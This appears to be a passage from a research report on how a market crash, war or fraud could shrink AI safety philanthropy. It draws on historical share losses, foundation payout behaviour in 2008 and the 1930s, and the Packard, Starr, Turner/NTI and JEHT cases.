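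Official prices can also mislead. Nazi Germany held down consumer prices from 1936 and propped up share prices from 1943, which hid much of the fall in the real value of German shares until the controls lapsed in 1948. Official prices therefore show a real loss of 89 percent in that year alone. Barro and Ursúa consider the loss of 85 percent for the whole period from 1939 to 1948 more reliable.

Annual figures also understate how far shares fall at their lowest point. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by 89 percent between September 1929 and July 1932, far more than the 55 percent in the table. Barro and Ursúa measure from the end of one year to the end of another, count dividends and adjust for falling consumer prices. Their figure suits an investor who can wait, but a donor who had to sell in July 1932 to keep a promise would have faced a loss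 closer to 89 percent. Their annual method would not count the 2020 fall in American shares as a crash, because shares ended that year higher than they began it.

The only nuclear weapons used in any case in either study are the two bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, and no case comes close to a nuclear exchange between great powers. The data also include no crypto assets, since bitcoin only began in 2009. Cryptocurrency has never been through a depression in a large economy or a war between great powers. It fell along with shares in March 2020 and again in 2022, though it might still hold its value if people lost trust in governments and banks, as its supporters sometimes argue.

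### Losses that prices do not show

So far, wealth has meant the market price of a donor's assets. A catastrophe can also leave that price unchanged but prevent the donor from using the assets, which has much the same effect on a grantee waiting to be paid.

Stock exchanges can close in a crisis, leaving donors unable to sell their shares there. Barro and Ursúa have no annual share returns for Belgium, the Netherlands, Spain, Portugal, Mexico and even neutral Switzerland during wars and revolutions, mostly because the markets had shut. The Spanish gap runs from 1936 to 1940. Economists can estimate the loss by comparing prices before and after the gap, but that would not have helped a donor who needed to sell shares to pay salaries in 1938. The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for more than four months in 1914, although the United States was not yet in the war.

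Money in a bank is not always available either. In March 2013 the government of Cyprus closed the country's banks for almost two weeks, and depositors at the largest one lost nearly half of what they held above the insured limit. According to Barro, Belgium and the Netherlands forced bondholders after the Second World War to exchange their bonds for assets that were hard to sell, though neither country openly defaulted.

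Governments in crisis often impose capital controls, which are legal limits on moving money abroad. Cyprus kept some of its controls for two years. AI safety funding often crosses borders. If the United States restricted transfers during a war, a British laboratory could lose an American grant even though the donor was still rich and willing to pay.

Governments can tax the wealth that survives a crash. After its defeat, Japan imposed a one-off wealth tax in 1946, with a top rate of 90 percent. Money that a donor has already put into a foundation or a donor-advised fund may be safer, because charities are usually exempt from such taxes, but a government desperate for revenue can change the exemption. Owners also worry about confiscation. During the German hyperinflation of the early 1920s, the stock market valued the car manufacturer Daimler at the price of 327 of its cars. Barro mentions,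 as possible reasons, investors' fears that companies would have to pay war reparations or that communists would take them over.

Modern assets depend on working networks too. Bitcoin and ether are entries in records that many computers keep in agreement over the internet. If a war damaged power grids or undersea cables, a donor might be unable to transfer their cryptocurrency even if they still had the passwords. Shares and bank deposits are also electronic records, though banks and registrars keep backups and courts can settle ownership disputes. No large financial centre has had a long breakdown of this kind in the digital age, so any estimate of the losses would be a guess.

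Some shares, such as those under a lock-up or in an unlisted company like OpenAI, are hard to sell even in good times. A depression would make them even harder to sell, because companies tend to postpone listings when prices are low, and private buyers become scarce or demand large discounts.

### Illustration: a $10 billion fortune

A hypothetical donor has $10 billion, half in technology shares, a fifth in cryptocurrency and the rest in a diversified portfolio of other shares and bonds. Technology shares then fall by 60 percent, cryptocurrency by 75 percent and the diversified portfolio by 20 percent. These percentages are invented, but the fall in technology shares is smaller than the Nasdaq's after 2000, and the fall in cryptocurrency is about the same as bitcoin's in 2021–22.

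| Holding | Before | Fall | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology shares | $5.0bn | 60% | $2.0bn |
| Cryptocurrency | $2.0bn | 75% | $0.5bn |
| Diversified portfolio | $3.0bn | 20% | $2.4bn |
| **Total** | **$10.0bn** | **51%** | **$4.9bn** |

The donor has lost $5.1 billion and has $4.9 billion left. Technology shares account for $3 billion of the loss, so the result depends more on how far they fall than on anything else in the calculation. If they fall by 36 percent, as the Nasdaq did in 2022, and everything else stays the same, the donor keeps $6.1 billion. If they fall by 78 percent, as the Nasdaq did after 2000, the donor keeps $4.0 billion. If cryptocurrency became worthless instead, the total would drop only from $4.9 billion to $4.4 billion.

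The table's mildest assumption is that the diversified portfolio falls by 20 percent. That is plausible for a technology crash, especially if the portfolio contains many bonds, but it could easily be too low for a depression. If the diversified portfolio instead lost 53 percent, the average for shares in Barro and Ursúa's joint cases, the donor would keep $3.9 billion, slightly less than after a repeat of the Nasdaq's fall of 2000–02.

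All of these totals assume that the donor can sell. If a lock-up or a closed exchange prevents the sale of the technology shares, the donor can spend only $2.9 billion of the $4.9 billion. If the company that holds the cryptocurrency also freezes withdrawals, that amount falls to $2.4 billion.

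## How foundations cut grants in 2008 and in the 1930s

A donor who loses half their money will probably give less. How much less, and how soon, depends on the donor's spending rules and existing commitments. American foundations provide the best evidence because they report their assets and grants every year, and most of them lost heavily in the 2008 financial crisis.

### From a fall in assets to a fall in grants

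American law requires private foundations to pay out at least about 5 percent of their assets each year, in grants and certain other charitable expenses. A foundation that pays more than the minimum may count the excess towards later years, according to *Foundation Growth and Giving Estimates* (Lawrence and Mukai, 2010), written for the Foundation Center, which collected data on American foundations.

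The legal minimum payout gives grantees little protection in a crash because it depends on the value of a foundation's assets. If the assets halve, the minimum soon halves too. Many foundations pay out more than the minimum. Craig (2008), in *New Financial Realities*, put the average payout at 6.4 percent of assets in 2007.

A foundation with a fixed payout rate can apply it to the latest value of its assets, so that grants fall as fast as the assets do. Or it can use asset averaging, which sets the year's grants from the average value over several years:

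Grants = payout rate × (A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₙ) ÷ n

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the asset values at the start of each of the last n years, including the current one. With n = 1 there is no averaging.

The hypothetical donor whose fortune fell from $10 billion to $4.9 billion shows the difference. Suppose this donor pays out 8 percent a year.

| Year | Assets | Grants without averaging | Grants with three-year averaging |
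|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | $10.0bn | $800m | $800m |
| First year after | $4.9bn | $392m | $664m |
| Second year after | $4.9bn | $392m | $528m |
| Third year after | $4.9bn | $392m | $392m |

In the first year after the crash, the average still includes two years at $10 billion, so it comes to $8.3 billion. Averaging gives grantees $408 million more over the three years. But the $664 million granted in the first year is 13.6 percent of what the donor has left, and in the table, investment returns are assumed to replace all of it. If they don't, the donor will have less to give from the fourth year on.

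Averaging works much better if the market recovers soon. If the donor regains half the loss by the second year and keeps it, grants fall from $664 million to $596 million and then $528 million, staying well above $392 million, and return to $596 million in the fourth year.

How much a foundation cuts its grants also depends on what happened before the crash. *How University Endowments Respond to Financial Market Shocks* (Brown, Dimmock and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of an endowment that grows from $70 million to $100 million in three years, then drops to $80 million. It pays out 5 percent of its three-year average. The payout stays at $4.5 million in the year after the loss, then falls to $4.3 million. A 20 percent loss leads to a cut of about 4 percent because the payout had lagged behind the endowment's growth during the boom.

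A donor that honors its existing commitments must cut new grants first. Suppose the hypothetical donor has already promised $400 million of each year's budget in multi-year grants. Without averaging, the $392 million left after the crash would not cover those promises. With averaging, the total budget falls by 17 percent, but the money for new grants falls by 34 percent, from $400 million to $264 million.

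Most statistics on foundation giving count the money paid in a year, regardless of when it was promised. That amount can differ widely from the new grants promised that year. Lawrence and Mukai report that the California Wellness Foundation awarded about $50 million in new grants in 2009 but paid out just over $32 million. Payments can also exceed new grants, and can stay high for a year or two after a funder has stopped making new commitments.

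### What foundations lost in 2008

Estimates of foundations' losses in 2008 range from 17 to 29 percent. In March 2009, Foundation Center's *Foundation Giving Grew Modestly in 2008 But Declines Expected in 2009* (2009) estimated that total assets had fallen 21.9 percent, based on market data and a survey of 1,225 large and mid-size foundations. A year later, with tax returns and annual reports available, the organisation's Lawrence and Mukai lowered the figure to 17.2 percent, or $117 billion.

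Surveys of big endowments found larger losses. Commonfund, a nonprofit that manages endowments, calculated an average investment loss of 26 percent at 221 private and 69 community foundations, according to *Foundation Endowments Dipped in 2008, but Giving Rose* (2009) in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, a trade newspaper. Barton and Wilhelm's *Many Foundations Have Lost Almost One-Third of Their Assets, Chronicle Study Finds* reported the newspaper's own figures, a median fall in assets of 29 percent at 57 grantmakers. The median was 28 percent after three more foundations were added.

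The estimates differ partly because Commonfund measured investment returns, while the Foundation Center measured total assets, which also include new gifts and new foundations. Boney, in *Foundation recovery likely slow*, gives this as the reason the Foundation Center's early estimate was lower than Commonfund's, but it can't be the main one. Foundations received $39.6 billion in gifts in 2008 and gave away $46.8 billion, so these flows should have made the fall in assets slightly larger than the investment loss.

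Foundation size probably matters more. Lawrence and Mukai found a median fall of 28.4 percent among the 25 largest foundations, close to the Chronicle's figure, so smaller foundations must have lost less on average. Some may have held more cash, and some ended their fiscal year before the worst of the autumn crash. A loss of 25 to 29 percent is the better guide for a large endowed foundation.

Even those foundations did better than the S&P 500, which fell 38.5 percent. The foundations in Commonfund's survey held on average only 27 percent of their money in American shares. Another 16 percent was in bonds and similar assets, which gained slightly, and 36 percent was in alternatives such as hedge funds and private equity, which lost 16 percent. Diversification protected them from the worst losses. The Starr Foundation, which held much of its portfolio in one insurance company, lost almost 57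 percent.

### Why giving fell less than assets

Lawrence and Mukai estimated that foundation giving fell by 8.4 percent in 2009, from $46.8 billion to $42.9 billion. That was by far the largest fall since the Foundation Center's records began in 1975, but it was about half as steep as the fall in foundations' assets.

In one survey, nearly two in five funders said they had drawn on their endowments to keep up their grants, and more than two thirds had cut administrative costs. The Gates Foundation, the largest in the country, raised its giving from $2.8 billion to $3 billion, while giving by all other foundations fell by an estimated 9.4 percent. Living donors and estates also kept giving money to foundations. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller and his wife Fiona put $705 million into theirs, and the John Templeton Foundation received $573 million from its founder's estate.

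Asset averaging helped too, though estimates of how many foundations used it differ. Craig writes that most foundations meant to last forever average their assets over twelve quarters, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Taking a Big Hit* (2009) says that most philanthropies average over five years. In the Foundation Center's survey, about four in five foundations based their budgets mainly on assets, but only a little more than a quarter of those, or roughly one in five of all foundations, used an average of several years. Half of the foundations that budgeted by assets used only the previous year's value.

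The estimate that foundation giving fell 8.4 percent in 2009 was much too high. The Foundation Center was still using it in October 2010, but six months later it had actual data for 2009. Its *Foundation Giving Held Steady in 2010* (2011) put giving in 2010 at $45.7 billion, virtually unchanged from 2009 and 2.1 percent below 2008, so giving in 2009 must have fallen by only about 2 percent. Older articles that quote the 8.4 percent figure overstate the cut by a factor of four.

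Other forecasts were also too pessimistic. Craig had expected giving to fall by about 6.5 percent between 2007 and 2009, but it rose by about 3 percent. In November 2009 the Foundation Center predicted that giving would fall that year by an amount near the high end of a range of 8 to 13 percent, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Giving Faces Steeper Decline Than Expected* (2009). The Foundation Center based its estimates on surveys of foundations that accounted for only about a third of giving, and respondents may have been more pessimistic during the crisis than their boards turned out to be.

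The revised total makes endowed foundations' giving look steadier than it was, because it includes operating foundations, which run their own programmes. The largest of these belong to drug companies and give away medicines. Giving by operating foundations appears to have risen from $3.9 billion in 2008 to about $4.4 billion in 2010. Independent foundations, which include most endowed ones, gave $33.8 billion in 2008. The Foundation Center's figures for 2010 imply that they gave between $32.5 billion and $32.8 billion in 2009, a fall of 3 to 4 percent.

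The averages also conceal very different decisions by individual foundations. These are the plans that five of them described to the Chronicle in early 2009:

| Foundation | Fall in assets in 2008 | Planned grants in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Ralph M. Parsons | 37% | About $14m, down from $19.1m |
| George Gund | 35% | About $17m, a cut of up to $3m |
| Geraldine R. Dodge | 32% | A cut of about $5m |
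| James Irvine | 26% | About $80m, unchanged |
| MacArthur | 24% | $260m, unchanged |

MacArthur's president, Jonathan Fanton, said the foundation could hold its grants steady because it had saved money in the boom years, when some charity leaders were urging foundations to spend more.

New charities and projects suffered more than established ones. In early 2009, 63 percent of the foundations in the Foundation Center's survey expected to make fewer grants, smaller ones, or both. Several told the Chronicle that they were avoiding multiyear commitments. Steven Lawrence, the Foundation Center's director of research, told Boney that foundations were mostly supporting organisations they had long funded.

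### Cutting by more than the rule requires

The Parsons Foundation cut its grants by 27 percent even though it averaged its assets over five years. Wendy Garen, its chief executive, told the Chronicle that "nothing can smooth what happened", but averaging should have smoothed most of it. If the foundation's assets had been steady for four years and then fallen by 37 percent, the five-year average would have dropped by only about 7 percent, or less if they had been growing before the crash. Most of the cut must therefore have been a choice. Garen explained the choice by saying that spending more would have threatened the endowment, and that nobody could say whether the need would be greater three or four years later.

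The Commonwealth Fund, a health policy foundation where Craig was chief operating officer, made a similar choice. Its investments lost 27 percent in 2008. It planned to cut spending by about 15 percent in the first year, 10 percent in the second and 8 percent in the third, for a total cut of about 30 percent. Craig wrote that the foundation preferred to cut early rather than hope for the best.

He had the 1970s in mind. Between 1968 and 1982, many foundations lost at least two thirds of their assets after inflation. Poor returns and high inflation caused most of the loss, but foundations made it worse by spending at the old rate because they believed the bad times would soon end. Cutting grants early may save a foundation if a downturn lasts a decade, but it harms grantees needlessly if the downturn is short, and nobody knows at the start how long it will last.

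Brown and colleagues tested whether such cuts are common. They studied about 200 American research universities from 1987 to 2009, and compared universities of the same type, in the same state and year, that had losses of different sizes. The endowments roughly followed their own payout rules after good years, but many paid out less than the rules implied after bad years.

The researchers knew the exact payout rule for 69 universities. When one of these endowments lost an amount equal to 10 percent of the university's annual budget, it paid out about half a percentage point less of its assets than its rule called for. On a normal payout of 5 percent, that is a cut of about a tenth, in addition to any cut the rule itself required. Legal limits on spending from donated funds did not explain the result.

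The effect came from universities whose endowment was within 10 percent of its value when the current president took office. Brown and colleagues think presidents want to avoid leaving a smaller endowment than they inherited, and call this behaviour endowment hoarding.

Rosen and Sappington (2019), in *The Impact of Endowment Shocks on Payouts*, disagree. They studied more than 700 universities over the same period and found that payouts responded as strongly to gains as to losses. Their larger sample includes many institutions that depend less on their endowments. Hoarding may be limited to some of the research universities, so it is best treated as a possibility rather than a general rule. But the Parsons and Commonwealth cases do show that a foundation's trustees can abandon its payout rule when they no longer want to follow it.

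### Foundation-funded science in the Great Depression

We can learn little from the 2008 crisis about a slump that lasts for years. The 1930s are closer to that case. Before the Second World War, the American government paid for little university research outside agriculture and a few other applied fields. Scientists who wanted money for a project often turned to a handful of foundations, above all those created by John D. Rockefeller and Andrew Carnegie, much as AI safety researchers now rely on a few donors.

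The Rockefeller Foundation's *Annual Report 1933* covers the worst year of the Depression. The foundation received $8.3 million in income and refunds that year but could pay out $14.8 million because it had started the year with $52.8 million set aside for earlier promises. Universities and research institutes received about $3.3 million for research programmes, and fellowships and small grants came to another $1.5 million. The foundation's trouble might hardly have affected a scientist whose grant was approved in 1930.

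The accounts imply that the foundation committed only about $8.2 million to new grants in 1933, almost exactly its income for the year. If new commitments stayed at that level, annual payments would fall by about 45 percent from $14.8 million once the old commitments ran out. At the end of the year the foundation had $3 million free for new projects. One year's accounts can't show how much of this the Depression caused, since the foundation might have planned to slow down anyway.

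The foundation also let $6.1 million of previously authorised spending lapse in 1933 and returned it to its capital. That was more than a tenth of the money it had set aside. The lapsed sums may have depended on conditions that the recipients didn't meet, such as raising matching funds, which would have been hard that year.

Falling prices helped grantees who still got paid. American consumer prices fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, so a grant fixed in dollars in 1929 bought about a third more four years later. In a war with high inflation, a multi-year grant could instead lose much of its value before the last payment arrived.

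The Rockefeller Foundation also narrowed the range of science it supported. Its president, Max Mason, wrote that the work had been "vitally changed in scope". In medicine and the natural sciences, it now concentrated on mental health and the sciences that could support a study of human behaviour. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Warren Weaver, who ran the natural sciences division, moved its emphasis to experimental biology after it had supported the physical sciences for more than a decade. His programme lasted until 1951 and helped create the field he named molecular biology.

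The Depression may not fully explain the rise of molecular biology, since Weaver had arrived in 1932 with his own ideas about where science should go and might have chosen biology in a boom as well. Physics also kept some support. *Rockefeller Foundation Contributions to Physics Research*, an article from the Rockefeller Archive Center, describes later money for radioactive tracers, used partly in physics laboratories. Still, a funder with less money has to choose, and in a field with few funders its choice can decide which lines of research survive.

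The Carnegie Corporation, a foundation with about $135 million, had paid for many research centres in the early twentieth century. In the Depression its income fell, and it spent some of what remained on relief. According to Time, its president reported $992,750 of emergency grants, including $250,000 for New York City's unemployed and $25,000 for the Metropolitan Opera. If the endowment earned 5 percent a year, these grants used about a seventh of a year's income, money that would otherwise have been available for the corporation's usual work in education. The president also reported that fewer new ideas were reaching the corporation, perhaps because people with insecure jobs were less inclined to propose anything ambitious.

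The Rockefeller Foundation faced a second emergency in 1933, when European scholars lost their posts for political reasons. It helped pay their salaries at universities willing to take them on. The foundation therefore had new demands on its money while its income was falling.

### How AI safety donors differ

Foundations in 2008 had far more diversified wealth than most of the large AI safety donors have now. Their assets fell by 25 to 29 percent, about half of what the hypothetical technology investor lost. Tallinn's fortune, about 94 percent of it in Anthropic shares, could fall much further than that, and it may also be harder to sell. Universities with more money in hedge funds, private equity and other assets that are hard to sell made larger staff cuts in downturns, according to *The Effect of Endowment Shocks on University Operations* (2010), the US National Bureau of Economic Research's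 summary of an early version of the study by Brown and colleagues. Shares under a lock-up are at least as hard to sell as those assets.

A market recovery also limited the damage after 2008. Foundation assets rose by an estimated 3.3 percent in 2009, even after that year's grants, and by the end of 2010 they were within about 10 percent of their 2007 peak. Total giving passed its 2008 record in 2011, though not after adjusting for inflation. Foundations that had drawn on their endowments to protect their grantees could stop before the gap became dangerous. In a depression that halved a donor's wealth for a decade, drawing on the endowment would only have postponed the cut.

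The most important difference may be that the main AI safety donors are alive and follow no published payout rule. The 5 percent minimum applies only to assets inside a private foundation, so no law sets a minimum for what Moskovitz, Tuna or Tallinn give from their personal wealth. Tallinn's former pledge did the opposite of averaging by basing his minimum on the year's lowest ether price.

The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Charities Face a Steep Climb to Make Up Losses From the Recession* reports that donations by living Americans fell by 17.5 percent over 2008 and 2009. But most of those donors were ordinary people, many of whom had lost their jobs or feared losing them. A billionaire who gives away less than 1 percent of their wealth each year can lose half that wealth and keep giving the same amount. The choice is theirs, and past data on endowments can't predict it. Open Philanthropy,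 for example, raised its funding bar in 2022 although no formula required it to.

Coefficient Giving could also plan to almost triple its AI giving in 2026 because it doesn't have to follow a payout formula. A foundation with a fixed payout rate, three-year averaging and previously steady assets could triple its grants in one year only if its assets rose sevenfold. Averaging would have made the field smaller today, with less funding to lose.

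Multi-year commitments are the feature of these earlier crises that applies best to AI safety funding. If Coefficient keeps its promises to Redwood and Epoch AI, a crash in 2027 would affect their funding later than a new laboratory's. As in 1933, total payments could stay high for a while after new commitments had collapsed, so new awards would be an earlier sign of trouble.

Donors would also face competing claims on their money, as the Rockefeller and Carnegie foundations did. By early 2009, almost 50 American grantmakers had pledged more than $100 million for recession relief or research on the crisis. In a severe pandemic, Coefficient Giving would have strong reasons to move money from AI safety to its work on global health and biosecurity, even if its donors' wealth had not fallen.

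## Foundations that depended on one stock or one manager

Four American cases are closer to the situation of a donor with nearly everything in one company than the foundation averages of 2008 are. In three, a share price collapsed, and in the fourth, a fraudulent investment manager lost the donors' money. One of the four, Ted Turner's pledge to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, paid for work on catastrophic risks.

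### The Packard Foundation

Before he died in 1996, David Packard, co-founder of the computer company Hewlett-Packard (HP), encouraged the trustees of his family's foundation to keep its HP shares, and they did. The David and Lucile Packard Foundation's assets fell 63 percent, from $13.1 billion in 1999 to $4.8 billion at the end of 2002, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cutting Its Losses* (2003). The Los Angeles Times' *HP Charity to Cut Staff, Slash Grants* (2002) reported that more than 70 percent of the endowment was in HP and another 15 percent in Agilent, a company HP had spun off. HP's share price dropped from above $68 in 2000 to $12.94 in September 2002.

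Other large foundations lost much less. Their median fall in assets was 10 percent in 2001 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Foundation Assets Sag*, 2002) and 9 percent in 2002 (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *No More Wiggle Room*, 2003).

Packard cut its budget for new grants from $455 million in 2001 to $229 million in 2002 and $200 million in 2003. It laid off 60 of its 160 staff, including the director of its science programmes. But it honoured every multi-year grant it had promised, and expected to pay out 8.6 percent of its assets in 2003, roughly $400 million, which was twice its budget for new grants. As at the Rockefeller Foundation in 1933, payments fell less than new commitments.

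Packard's cuts were uneven. The foundation ended a programme that had spent more than $20 million on science teaching at 30 Native American colleges, a cause with few other donors. Its funding for arts groups fell from $15 million in 2001 to $3.5 million in 2003. But it kept paying a $230 million grant to a children's hospital named after Lucile Packard, and gave $32 million to a marine research institute that David Packard had founded. A consultant who had worked with the foundation complained that it was protecting the family's commitments at the expense of more strategic work. If AI safety donors behaved the same way, Tallinn's grantees might do fairly well, because AI risk is his main cause, whereas Moskovitz and Tuna also have large commitments to global health.

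Packard warned its grantees in September 2002 that it would not renew many grants, which at least gave them time to prepare, and it set aside at least $20 million to help those it was dropping. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which studies how government budgets affect poorer Americans, got 8 percent of its $7.9 million budget from Packard. The center had already cut several hundred thousand dollars from its 2002 budget as share prices fell, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Packard’s Spending Cuts Cause Budget Woes for a Budget Expert*.

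A foundation recovers more slowly than a share index because it spends part of what remains every year. If Packard had earned 8 percent a year on its $4.8 billion and paid out 5 percent, it would have taken about 34 years to return to $13.1 billion. With returns of 10 percent, it would have taken about 21. In summer 2002, after most of the loss had already occurred, the trustees decided to halve the holdings in HP and Agilent by the end of 2007. Selling also meant giving up part of any rebound.

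### The Starr Foundation

The Starr Foundation's wealth came from Cornelius Starr, who founded the insurance business that became American International Group (AIG). Barton and Wilhelm reported that the foundation lost $1.7 billion in 2008, or almost 57 percent, so its assets must have fallen from about $3 billion to about $1.3 billion that year.

Starr had some warning, because worry was growing in early 2008 about the credit default swaps AIG had sold, which are contracts that insure investors against losses on debt. In May Starr sued AIG, claiming that misleading statements about the risk had led the foundation to keep shares it would otherwise have sold. AIG's shares had by then fallen 38 percent from their high a year earlier, according to Insurance Journal's *Greenberg’s Starr Foundation Sues AIG, Alleging Fraud over Credit Losses* (2008). The American government had to rescue the company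 that September.

The foundation had also begun to diversify. AIG shares had once made up about 90 percent of its portfolio, but its president, Florence Davis, said it had sold two thirds of them between 2006 and 2008. Salem Press, a reference publisher, puts the holding at more than fifteen million shares. Fifteen million shares were worth about $1.1 billion at the 2007 high, so even if they had become worthless, that would not explain the whole loss. The rest probably came from Starr's other investments, which fell in the general crash, and from the grants it paid that year.

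Davis promised that Starr would honour its existing commitments. It is unclear how much Starr cut new grants or which grantees suffered. Wikipedia's undated entry *The Starr Foundation* puts its usual grants at $100 million to $200 million a year. Grants in that range would have used 8 to 15 percent of the remaining assets each year, so Starr probably made some cuts.

### Ted Turner and the Nuclear Threat Initiative

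Turner, the founder of the television channel CNN, set up the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in January 2001 with Sam Nunn, a former US senator. NTI works to prevent the use and spread of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Turner promised it $50 million a year for five years, according to the Belfer Center's *Turner and Nunn Take on Nuclear Threat*. The $250 million was to come from his shares in AOL Time Warner, formed by the merger of the internet firm AOL and Time Warner. NTI planned to spend the money and then close.

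The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) committed about $35 million in its first year, its president Joan Rohlfing recalled in Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2011). But by October 2002 AOL Time Warner's shares had lost nearly 80 percent of their value. NTI's *2002 Annual Report* puts its total commitments since January 2001 at just over $38 million, so if Rohlfing remembered correctly, NTI made almost no new commitments in its second year. Charles Curtis, who helped Nunn run NTI, recalled that without new donors it was "basically facing a wind-down".

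Turner had also made large promises to other causes. The value of his shares fell from nearly $7.5 billion in February 2001 to about $1.6 billion in September 2002, according to AccessWDUN's *Turner Foundation cutting back donations* (2002), an Associated Press story. AccessWDUN (2002) reported in December that he had yet to pay half of the $1 billion he had pledged to United Nations causes. He also owed NTI roughly $200 million. Together, the unpaid amounts came to more than 40 percent of the September value of his shares.

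Turner's losses affected the organizations he funded in different ways. The United Nations Foundation, which he had created to spend his billion-dollar pledge, agreed to wait years longer for the rest of the money. The Turner Foundation, his family's environmental fund, dismissed two thirds of its staff and refused new requests for 2003, but honoured its multi-year pledges. Preston (2008) reported in *The Long View* that NTI eventually received about $74 million, or 30 percent of the original pledge. As late as September 2002, the Associated Press had reported that Turner would keep paying both big pledges.

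NTI's founding pledge was made in shares, so NTI took the risk that their price would fall. Anthropic's founders have also pledged shares. A nonprofit that bases long-term plans on those shares' current dollar value would be in much the same position as NTI in early 2001.

NTI survived by finding other donors. Warren Buffett, whose investment company had largely avoided internet shares, pledged $2.5 million in October 2002. According to AccessWDUN's *Billionaire Warren Buffett gives money, advice to Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2002), Nunn hoped Buffett's name would attract more support. In July 2003 NTI became a public charity, a legal form for organisations with a broader base of support. Carnegie Corporation gave it nearly $4 million from 2004, and the financier Peter Peterson also contributed. Buffett later pledged $50 million towards an international bank of nuclear fuel.

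These gifts took years to arrive, and some paid only for particular projects. Buffett's first pledge equalled 5 percent of the $50 million that Turner had planned to give each year. NTI still exists and thanks Coefficient Giving as one of its funders (NTI, 2026). Its operating budget was about $21 million in 2024, according to Impala's database profile *Nuclear Threat Initiative Inc*. That is well below Turner's original plan, even before adjusting for more than two decades of inflation.

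Turner's wealth did not recover in time for him to restore the pledge. Preston put Turner's fortune at about $2.3 billion in 2008, down from nearly $10 billion in 2000. But Turner stayed on as NTI's co-chair and helped persuade richer people to support his causes.

### The JEHT Foundation

The JEHT Foundation funded criminal justice reform, human rights work and fair elections. It gave away $26.4 million in 2006, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Three Foundations Close After Losing Money in Alleged Ponzi Scheme*. It had no endowment, so the property heiress Jeanne Levy-Church and her husband Kenneth gave it money each year. Bernard Madoff managed their fortune. He was running a Ponzi scheme, in which a manager pays earlier investors with money from later ones and reports false profits.

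Police arrested Madoff on 11 December 2008. Four days later JEHT announced that it had stopped all grants and would close at the end of January. Blue Mass Group's *Many Justice Related Foundations Closing Due to the Madoff Ponzi Scheme* (2009) quotes an email in which the foundation told grantees it could not pay outstanding grants or the remaining instalments of multi-year ones.

A project's fate therefore depended on whether its money had already arrived. A centre at Brown University had received its whole grant and could finish its work, according to The Brown Daily Herald's *Ponzi scheme wipes out foundation that gave to U* (2009). The Equal Justice Initiative, which challenges life sentences for people convicted of crimes committed at 13 or 14, was still waiting for the first instalment of a three-year, $1.5 million grant that would have covered 85 percent of the programme's budget.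 It had 20 active cases and could not afford to take on another 53, The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Feeling the Loss* (2009) reported.

Human Rights First lost more than $1 million a year from JEHT and the Picower Foundation combined. It laid off 11 of its 68 staff and planned to cut its budget by more than 20 percent. Picower also announced that it would close. It had reported assets of $950 million in 2007, but Madoff managed virtually all of them, so its endowment was no safer than annual gifts from a donor whose money he also managed.

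Two other foundations, Atlantic Philanthropies and the Open Society Institute, promised emergency help for JEHT's grantees. They and the Ford Foundation hired a consultant to assess the grantees' needs, but Atlantic and Open Society made no long-term commitment to replace the money. The Vera Institute of Justice had expected nearly $2 million from JEHT in 2009, and the Public Welfare Foundation gave it $200,000.

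The rescuers could help because their wealth had held up. George Soros, who financed Open Society, made $1.1 billion from his hedge fund in 2008, and Atlantic's endowment fell by only about 15 percent. AI safety donors could probably help in the same way after a fraud that hit only one of them, but less easily after a crash in AI shares.

### Donors who shrink and donors who vanish

The table compares what happened to the money and the grantees.

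| Case | Cause | Speed | Warning | Help from other funders | Grantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packard | Price fall | About three years | Months for most grantees | Scarce for some programmes | Programmes ended, but Packard kept its promises |
| Starr | Price fall; Starr alleged fraud | Mostly within 2008 | AIG shares falling since 2007 | Unclear | Unclear |
| Turner and NTI | Price fall | Less than two years | Falling share price | Buffett, Carnegie, Peterson and others | NTI survived |
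| JEHT | Fraud by manager | Four days | None | Mostly emergency grants | Layoffs and cancelled projects |

Between 2001 and 2003, Packard's annual budget for new grants fell by $255 million, roughly ten times what JEHT gave away in a year. But Packard still had billions of dollars and a staff who could decide what to keep, warn grantees and meet earlier promises. JEHT's grantees all lost their funding at once, including those with signed multi-year grants. Such grants protect a laboratory if its donor becomes poorer, but offer little protection if the donor has no money left.

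A fall in share prices usually reduces a donor's wealth without wiping it out, unless the company fails or the donor has borrowed heavily against the shares. Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation assets and Tallinn's other investments would partly protect their grantees in an AI crash. FTX's collapse in 2022 was closer to the JEHT case because the source of the money disappeared within days.

The comparison with AI safety has limits. Packard and Starr were endowed foundations whose original donors had died, whereas Turner, like the main AI safety donors, could decide each year how much of his own fortune to give. NTI had a famous former senator raising money for it, and few AI safety laboratories have anyone similar. Press reports tend to cover large, well-known grantees, so these accounts may omit small organisations that closed. Coefficient Giving is also harder to replace than any of these donors.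 If it cut its AI giving by the same share as Packard did, the other funders on Manifund's list would have to give about two thirds more to fill the gap.

### Would selling earlier have meant more grants?

Founders who keep their shares can reply that they would have much less to give away if they had sold early. Starr's history supports them. The foundation had $15 million when Cornelius Starr died in 1968, and it gave more than $2 billion over the next four decades. If it had invested the $15 million elsewhere at 10 percent a year and made no grants, it would have had about $680 million after forty years. Later gifts of shares may explain part of the difference, but AIG's growth must explain much of it.

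A similar argument applies to Packard. It gave about $100 million a year in the mid-1990s, according to *The David and Lucile Packard Foundation*, an Encyclopedia.com entry. Even after the crash, its budget for new grants was twice that. "We had a great run," its chief financial officer, George Vera, told the Chronicle. Tallinn's investment in Anthropic is an even more extreme example.

Whether Turner gained from keeping his fortune mainly in one company depends on the dates. It had made him rich before 1997, when he pledged $1 billion, about a third of his wealth, so he had roughly $3 billion. By 2008 he had $2.3 billion left and had paid $766 million to the United Nations Foundation and NTI, a total of about $3.1 billion. He had therefore gained almost nothing in eleven years, even before inflation. If he had sold near the peak in 2000, he could have paid both pledges in full and still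 had billions left, but he had no way of knowing that it was the peak.

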